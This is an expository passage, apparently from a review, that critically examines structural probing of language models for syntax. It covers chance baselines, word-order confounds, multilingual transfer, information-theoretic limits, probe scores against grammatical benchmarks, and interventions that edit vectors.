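Vigneaux and colleagues applied the structural probe to the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled single words. UUAS was between 8.4% and 9.3% at all 13 points they tested, compared with a best score of 81.5% for BERT-base. The effect of distance also disappeared. In their regression across grammatical relations, the coefficient for mean log distance went from −0.252 to −0.002. They conclude that the shuffled model does not recover dependency trees at any depth, and that their findings about distance in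 normal models are not artefacts of the treebank or the scoring.

A UUAS of 9.3% is what random trees would score. A random tree over n words contains any given edge with probability 2/n, so it gets just under two of the n − 1 true edges right on average, however long the sentence is. The training portion of the Penn Treebank has 800,466 scored edges in 39,832 sentences, or about 20 per sentence. Chance is therefore about 9.5%, or slightly less because sentence lengths vary.

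This is why recall does not fall with linear distance, because a random tree is equally likely to link any two words in a sentence, however far apart they are. The flat curve is still evidence that the scoring method does not create a distance effect by itself, but it does not show how a working probe would behave on a model without syntax.

The scores for single relations are equally hard to interpret. For example, Vigneaux and colleagues attribute the low score for fixed multiword expressions to the loss of familiar word sequences, but the development data contain only 51 edges of this type. At chance, the probe would find about five of them, give or take two, so a low score may be just noise.

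More importantly, the probe failed to recover even word order. A chain linking each word to the next scores 48.9% UUAS on the Penn Treebank's test sentences without any language model. The regression by Ravishankar and colleagues suggests that position can be read from this same shuffled model. The estimates are probably too imprecise to give an exact chain, but even a rough position should raise UUAS above chance. Word identity should help too, since Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered 26.8% of edges from ELMo's context-free vectors.

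A lack of syntax is therefore not enough to explain the result. The structural probe may be unable to separate useful information from the rest of these vectors, or there may be a technical fault, such as vectors matched to the wrong words. Neither explanation has direct support. One check would be to run the same procedure on the normally trained RoBERTa from the 2021 study, which differs from the shuffled model only in its training text, whereas BERT-base also differs in its tokenization and how it was trained.

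The 2021 scores are much higher. The linear parsing probe attached 57.2% of words correctly on the same treebank. UAS is stricter than UUAS because it also requires the correct direction, so the metric cannot explain the gap. The type of probe probably explains part of it. A parsing probe trains directly on the choice of head and can treat the two words differently, so it can learn that determiners attach to a noun on their right. The structural probe has to fit the distances between all pairs of words using only the difference between their vectors. Still, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered 59.8% of edges from an untrained network, so the method does not generally fall to chance when a model has learned no syntax.

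### Languages with different word orders

All these shuffled models were trained on English, and Sinha and colleagues leave open whether languages with freer word order would give similar results. According to Ravishankar and colleagues, case endings in Finnish and Turkish often identify the subject and object, while word order mainly marks the topic or emphasis. A probe that relied on fixed word order should perform worse in such languages.

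Chi and colleagues' scores for multilingual BERT allow a rough test. As with BERT-base on the Penn Treebank, comparing the probe's UUAS with the chain's gives a minimum for the probe's recall on edges between non-neighbouring words. The table lists this minimum for eight of the 11 languages. The last column shows the UUAS for each language when the probe is trained on the other ten.

| Language | Edges between non-neighbours | UUAS, trained on the same language | Minimum recall on those edges | UUAS, trained on other languages |
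|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57.2% | 83.4% | 71% | 75.1% |
| Czech | 54.6% | 83.7% | 70% | 77.8% |
| English | 58.5% | 80.1% | 66% | 68.9% |
| Latvian | 53.0% | 77.1% | 57% | 73.7% |
| Finnish | 49.9% | 76.3% | 53% | 70.7% |
| Chinese | 55.8% | 66.3% | 40% | 51.3% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 70.7% | 38% | 63.3% |
| Arabic | 42.9% | 72.8% | 37% | 70.4% |

Czech, Latvian and Finnish have case endings and fairly free word order, yet the probe recovers more than half of their longer edges. It does about as well in Czech as in German. However, freer order does not necessarily mean longer dependencies, and Czech, Latvian and Finnish have slightly fewer edges between non-neighbours than English. German had some of the longest dependencies in the comparison by Futrell and colleagues, and it has the highest minimum here. Latin and Turkish, which also have long dependencies, were not among the 11 languages.

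Across the 11 languages, the probe's UUAS correlates with the chain's at −0.47, and at −0.84 without Chinese, where both are fairly low. If the probe mainly linked neighbouring words, the correlation should be positive. This is only weak evidence against a simple preference for neighbours, because the languages differ in much besides word order. Chi and colleagues found that UUAS was 9.3 points higher on average in Czech, English, French, German and Spanish than in the other languages, and conventional parsers also tend to do better on Western European languages. The difference in distance Spearman was only 0.041.

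Transfer between languages is a stricter test of word-order rules. For instance, a probe that had learned to attach each determiner to the following noun should do badly in a language where determiners follow nouns. Training the probe on the ten languages other than the test language lowered the average UUAS only from 76.8% to 70.4%, well above the chain's 47.9%. But short dependencies are common to all these languages, so a preference for nearby words would also transfer. Chi and colleagues also could not rule out that some of the transfer comes from word pieces that the languages share.

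They tested one difference in word order directly, using French, which places some adjectives before the noun and others after it. They trained probes on languages that almost always use one of these orders, then measured how many adjective-noun edges in French each probe recovered.

| Usual order in the training language | French adjective before noun | French adjective after noun |
|---|---|---|
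| Adjective before noun (six languages) | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Adjective after noun (three languages) | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Both groups did slightly better on adjectives after the noun, so the order in the training language made no clear difference. The probes had not simply learned which side of a noun to search for its adjective. But adjectives are usually close to their nouns in either order, so a probe that linked nearby words, using some information about word class, would also pass this test.

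The space that the probe selects does contain some information about position. Chi and colleagues took the difference between each word's mapped vector and its head's, and plotted these differences in two dimensions. The differences formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations, although the probe was trained without relation labels. But adjectives before the noun clustered separately from those after it. Nouns in adverbial phrases, such as "morning" in "in the morning", generally clustered with subjects when they came near the start of the sentence and with objects otherwise. Definite articles at the start of a sentence also had their own cluster, but capitalization alone could explain this, since the model distinguishes capital letters.

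## From a recovered tree to the claim that a model encodes syntax

Papers that cite structural probing often conclude that language models encode syntax. Getting there from a probe's score takes four premises:

1. The probe recovers more of the tree than word order, sentence length and word identity allow.
2. What remains is syntactic, and not lexical or semantic.
3. It was in the model's vectors, and the probe did not learn it by itself.
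4. The model uses it.

Hewitt and Manning claim only that a linear map can recover tree distances from ELMo's and BERT's vectors. They make no claim about whether the models use the tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that Hewitt and Manning are "more reserved about their claims" than many papers that cite them.

### Three meanings of "encodes syntax"

The phrase can express at least three claims, and the confounds do not threaten them equally.

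| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| A tree is decodable from the vectors | A probe that recovers trees of new sentences | Few, but word order can make the score look more impressive than it is |
| The vectors represent a tree apart from surface order | Correct edges where word order, length and vocabulary would give wrong ones | Linear distance, word position, sentence length, word class, neighbouring words |
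| A tree guides the model's behaviour | Predictions that change with the tree as grammar requires | Interventions that also change position, unused copies of the tree |

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode a syntax tree from a model's vectors. A probe can decode nearly half of the true edges from vectors that contain only word position, so a tree can be partly decodable from a model that represents no syntax.

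The other two claims are independent. A model could represent the tree without using it, or it could use a tree stored in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

### More than word order, length and word identity

Hewitt and Manning's baselines support the first premise for simple cues. The probe on BERT-base scores 20 UUAS points higher than the probe on the untrained network, and it recovers most edges between non-neighbouring words. The chain baseline misses all of these edges because it only links neighbouring words.

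Diego-Simón and colleagues accept the premise, but their results are mixed. Their probes beat both baselines overall, yet a single prepositional phrase between subject and verb was enough to cause errors. Both can be true because in most corpus sentences the nearest word does not compete with the correct one. The overall result supports the first premise, but the errors count against the stronger claim that the probe recovers a tree independent of surface order.

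The failures might overstate the model's weakness. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that placing a sentence after a carefully designed prompt could give linguistically richer vectors, which a probe might parse better.

Kunz and Kuhlmann do not think beating such baselines is enough. The premise is well supported for position and sentence length but less so for nearby words, because nobody seems to have tested Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis directly on a structural probe.

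### Syntactic, lexical or semantic

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued in 2021 that no probing study had yet rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax. A parser only has to work on sentences people write, so it may use any clue, including meaning. But probing is supposed to answer a scientific question about syntax, and the generative tradition defines a sentence's grammaticality as separate from its meaning. They pointed out that researchers who compared the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences had usually taken care to separate grammaticality from meaning, while most researchers who trained syntactic probes had not.

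Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's experiment with invented words gives each side some support, since the probes' scores fell but BERT kept a large UUAS lead over the baselines. Even a near-perfect score on such sentences, they say, would not establish a deep understanding of syntax, because the probes recover only undirected, unlabelled edges.

Predicting relation labels is another way to estimate how much vocabulary contributes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict the grammatical relation between a word and its head from their vectors. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in 11 languages. The table gives the uncertainty about the relation, in bits, for five of those languages.

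| Language | Before seeing the words | With fastText | With BERT | Reduction by BERT, as share of fastText's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Korean | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 47% |
| Czech | 4.24 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 29% |
| Finnish | 4.42 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 14% |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 4% |

Pimentel and colleagues emphasise that BERT adds little. Its gain over fastText is largest in English, at 12% of the initial uncertainty, and is below 5% in several languages. The last column shows that in English BERT also removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains when only the words are known. Both calculations are correct, but they divide the gain by different amounts of uncertainty. Most of the information about a relation is lexical, and context can still resolve much of the rest.

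The task also specifies which word is the head, so it leaves out the part of parsing that a structural probe attempts. FastText vectors contain no information about word order, so BERT's gain could come partly from encoding which of the two words comes first. In English, this order helps distinguish subjects from objects.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) tried to separate syntax from meaning in vectors that represent whole sentences by removing averages associated with one or the other. Removing the syntactic averages made a linear classifier worse at identifying a sentence's sequence of word classes, but slightly improved the success rate of matching paraphrases by the similarity of their vectors. Removing the semantic averages mainly affected paraphrase matching.

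This is good evidence that some structural information can be separated from meaning, but not that it can be separated from surface order. A sequence of word classes determines the number of words in a sentence and the position of every noun and verb, so the classifier could succeed without any information about which words attach to which.

### In the vectors or learned by the probe

Pimentel and colleagues proved that asking whether a model's vectors contain syntactic information has a trivial answer. Let S be a sentence, R the vectors that BERT computes from it, and T a syntactic fact to be predicted, such as a word's relation to its head. The mutual information

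I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty H(T) about that fact. Computation can lose information about T but cannot create it, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S).

The reverse inequality holds if no two sentences get exactly the same vectors. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its vectors, so I(T; S) is at most I(T; R), and the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

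The same proof applies to an untrained network's vectors, which contain as much information about syntax as BERT's as long as they also differ for every sentence. It also applies to a plain list of the words and their positions, because that list fully specifies the sentence.

The theorem implies that no vectors can contain more of the tree than could in principle be recovered from the words and their order. The first premise therefore makes sense only as a claim about what a limited probe can extract with limited training data.

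Pimentel and colleagues argue that the choice between a probe extracting syntax and a probe learning the task is a false dichotomy. To measure information, they say, one should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one only gives a worse estimate. A perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but none about the model.

They acknowledged another reading, in which BERT makes the syntactic information in a sentence easier to extract, but knew of no satisfactory definition of ease. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units.

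Kunz and Kuhlmann reach a similar position from their experiments. They describe a continuum from vectors that contain nothing useful, so the probe must learn the whole task, to vectors that represent linguistic structure in a directly readable form. Real vectors probably lie in between. Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend treating vectors as collections of features that are more or less useful for a task, and comparing how accuracy changes as the probe gets smaller or has fewer training examples.

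Their case is strongest when a vector contains a useful feature but not a full tree. For example, a vector might record that a noun follows a preposition, and the probe could learn from this that the noun is unlikely to be the subject. High accuracy would then depend on both the model and the probe, and it would be unclear how much the model must contribute before it counts as encoding syntax.

This objection weakens the geometric claim less than it weakens the claim that the probe merely reads out a finished tree. Hewitt and Manning used one linear map for all sentences, including those outside the training data, and it worked much better on BERT than on an untrained network. Training on text therefore seems to have put information relevant to the tree into a form that a linear map can use, even if the probe also had to learn which directions to select. This supports a demanding form of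 decodability, but position or neighbouring words could still supply part of the information.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If probes measured the syntax that models use, models with better probe scores should presumably handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, RoBERTa and T5.

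They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 English test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

For each model, they trained three syntactic probes on the Penn Treebank with automatically generated Universal Dependencies parses. The probes were the ordinary structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal version of it, and a head-word probe, which learned to choose each word's head directly. Before training, they subtracted each word's input vector from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning. They scored the probes on the acceptable BLiMP sentences, using UUAS for the first two and the directed score, UAS, for the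 head-word probe.

A model with generally better vectors might do well on both probing and grammar, even if the two had no direct connection. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicted the distance between the vectors of two words from the same word class in GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors. In a separate check on 500 words in ten contexts each, the control probe's output for a word hardly varied with context.

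They fitted the regression

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (syntactic probe score) + β₂ × (control probe score) + error

both with and without the control term. The table shows results for one probe at a time. The p-values for individual phenomena include a correction for testing 13 of them.

| BLiMP sentences | Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
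| All | Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| All | Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Structural | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Orthogonal | −0.119 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Head-word | −0.205 | 1.0 | 0.041 |
| Anaphor agreement | Structural | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Anaphor agreement | Orthogonal | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.364 |
| Anaphor agreement | Head-word | 0.102 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
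| Irregular forms | Control | 0.287 | 0.009 | 0.299 |

Across all of BLiMP, a 10-point increase in UUAS was associated with only a 1.3-point increase in grammatical accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Adding the control lowered the structural probe's slope from 0.133 to 0.109. There was also no link between UUAS and accuracy on subject–verb agreement or on sentences in which a question word belongs to a later verb, although both seem to require the kind of edge that the probes predict.

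The exception was anaphor agreement, the matching of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because the control probe, which had no syntactic training, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about equally well. With so many comparisons, an isolated correlation is weak evidence that syntax is the cause.

They also looked at the edge that a judgement seems to depend on. In the example above it is prints–aggravate, because "prints" determines the form of the verb. On three of four difficult test sets, the probe and the model disagreed, with one right and the other wrong, in roughly 40% to 60% of cases for most models. These rates are hard to interpret by themselves. If a model were right 90% of the time and its probe 50%, they would disagree at least 40% of the time, even if the probe were right only when the model was.

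Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared UUAS between sentences a model judged correctly and those it misjudged. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had a significantly higher mean UUAS for the correctly judged sentences in at least five models. They conclude that probing does not predict grammatical performance and that direct tests of behaviour remain the gold standard.

The evidence against using a probe score to predict grammatical ability is strong, but the regression does not rule out a moderate relationship. An adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Several models also belong to the same family, so they are not fully independent.

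The word-order confound could weaken the relationship between UUAS and grammatical ability. One model's probe could get its UUAS partly from easily readable position information while another's gets the same score from syntax, so the two models could differ in grammatical ability but not in UUAS. The control probe does not address this, because it measures information about word meaning, not position. Repeating the regression with recall on long edges only would be a simple improvement.

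Nor did Agarwal and colleagues alter any vectors, so their results cannot show whether a particular model uses the tree that its probe recovers.

### Changing the tree inside the model

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested directly whether a model uses syntactic information by editing its vectors. In one of their sentences, BERT has to fill the gap in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". "Were" fits if the woman saw both of them falling, while "was" fits if the dog's fall is a separate event. The two readings have the same words around the gap but different trees.

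They trained a probe on one layer of the model. They then kept the probe fixed and adjusted the sentence's vectors in small steps until the probe's output came as close as possible to the tree for one reading. The remaining layers processed the edited vectors and predicted the missing word. If the model used the same information as the probe, editing the vectors toward the tree for the plural reading should make "were" more likely.

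In a large BERT model, edits were made with a three-layer distance probe on 243 sentences of this type. The plural tree raised the probability of plural verbs more than the singular tree did when the edit was made at any layer from 4 to 21. Sixty sentences of a second type, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", gave similar results. The linear distance probe had smaller effects, and the depth probe had no consistent effect. In a BERT model trained further to answer questions, no probe worked reliably, although the edited vectors contained the intended trees according to the probe.

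Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, proposed that such failures could be false negatives. If the vectors contain two copies of the tree, the probe may learn to read one while the model uses the other. Editing the copy the probe reads would then leave the model's predictions unchanged.

To look for redundancy, researchers split BERT-base's 768 numbers per word into two halves and estimated how much information each contained about tree depth. The halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the whole vector contained only 2.7, so the halves must largely repeat each other. It is less clear what information they share, because word class and word position also predict depth, and both halves could contain either one.

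Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of each vector from the probe during training, so that it could not depend on a single copy of the syntactic information. With 40% of the numbers hidden, edits based on the depth probe had a much larger effect on which verb BERT predicted than edits based on an ordinary one. They also found signs that some models with further training used syntax, and adding syntactic information to the vectors improved performance on a question-answering task. They take this as evidence that the earlier method had missed real effects.

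In these experiments, word order, sentence length and linear distance are identical for both readings, so they cannot explain why one target tree favours "were" and the other "was". But the edit may change the information about position in the vectors. The subject of "falling" on the singular reading is "dog", two positions away, while on the plural reading "falling" attaches to "boy", five positions away. An edit that made "dog" appear closer to the gap could favour "was" even if the model simply made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

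This is a realistic concern because, in BERT-large, some of the directions that predict tree distance also predict linear distance. Neither study reports checking whether a separate probe could still recover the original positions after the edit. Another useful check would be to make edits of the same size using a probe for linear distance. If these edits changed the verb just as much, the original result would be weak evidence for a tree.

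Newer work gives further reason to distinguish information a probe can read from information a model uses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes for various concepts to directions that strongly affect a model's later computation. The restricted probes were better than ordinary ones for steering the model's output, with median improvements from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, and they detected the concepts almost as well. Ordinary probes had therefore relied partly on directions with little influence on the model. The concepts were not specifically syntactic, but structural probes, like ordinary linear probes, select directions by how well they predict the answer.

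*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey, 2026) examines attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. Some of them specialise in syntactic relations, for example by attending from a verb to its subject. When Timkey forced such heads to attend to another noun, the model's predictions still agreed better with the subject. Timkey concludes that the information also reaches the prediction by other routes. This fits the idea of redundant copies and means that a component can track syntax closely without being essential to the model's grammatical behaviour.

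The fourth premise therefore has some direct support for particular constructions in BERT, but a high probe score does not establish it. Agarwal and colleagues' results do not contradict that support, because a model can use a tree even if differences in probe accuracy between models do not predict which model is better at grammar.

### Word order as part of syntax

One could object that word order is part of grammar and shouldn't be treated as a confound. English uses order to mark who does what, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words but have different subjects. Speakers also keep related words close together, so closeness is evidence about the tree. A model that relies on closeness may be doing what a competent reader does, and strictly controlling for linear distance can remove syntactic information along with the confound.

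The objection is right that word order is evidence about syntax, since any system that parses English has to use it. Pimentel and colleagues also describe an ordered sequence of words as containing syntactic information. A model that uses the distance between words to predict the next one is using a real regularity of the language, so its behaviour may be sensitive to grammar even if it never builds a tree.

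But a model that uses word order to work out a tree differs from one that stores the order and leaves the probe to turn it into a tree. Only sentences in which word order and syntax point to different answers can distinguish these cases. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", "keys" is the subject, and it would still be the subject however many nouns came between it and the verb. A preference for the nearest noun would wrongly pick "cabinet", and English has no rule that matches this preference. The results of Someya and colleagues indicate that BERT-large rarely follows it when choosing a verb form. If a probe on such a model links the verb to the nearest noun, the probe may be failing to read information that the model has.

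The usual scores also give no direct credit for using word order to distinguish subject from object, as English grammar does. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have the same undirected tree, with an edge from the verb to each noun, so UUAS does not depend on identifying the subject. Information about which words are close together does raise UUAS. A fairer test of this ability would score the direction and type of each edge, as the Polar Probe can, on sentences where closeness alone gives the wrong answer.
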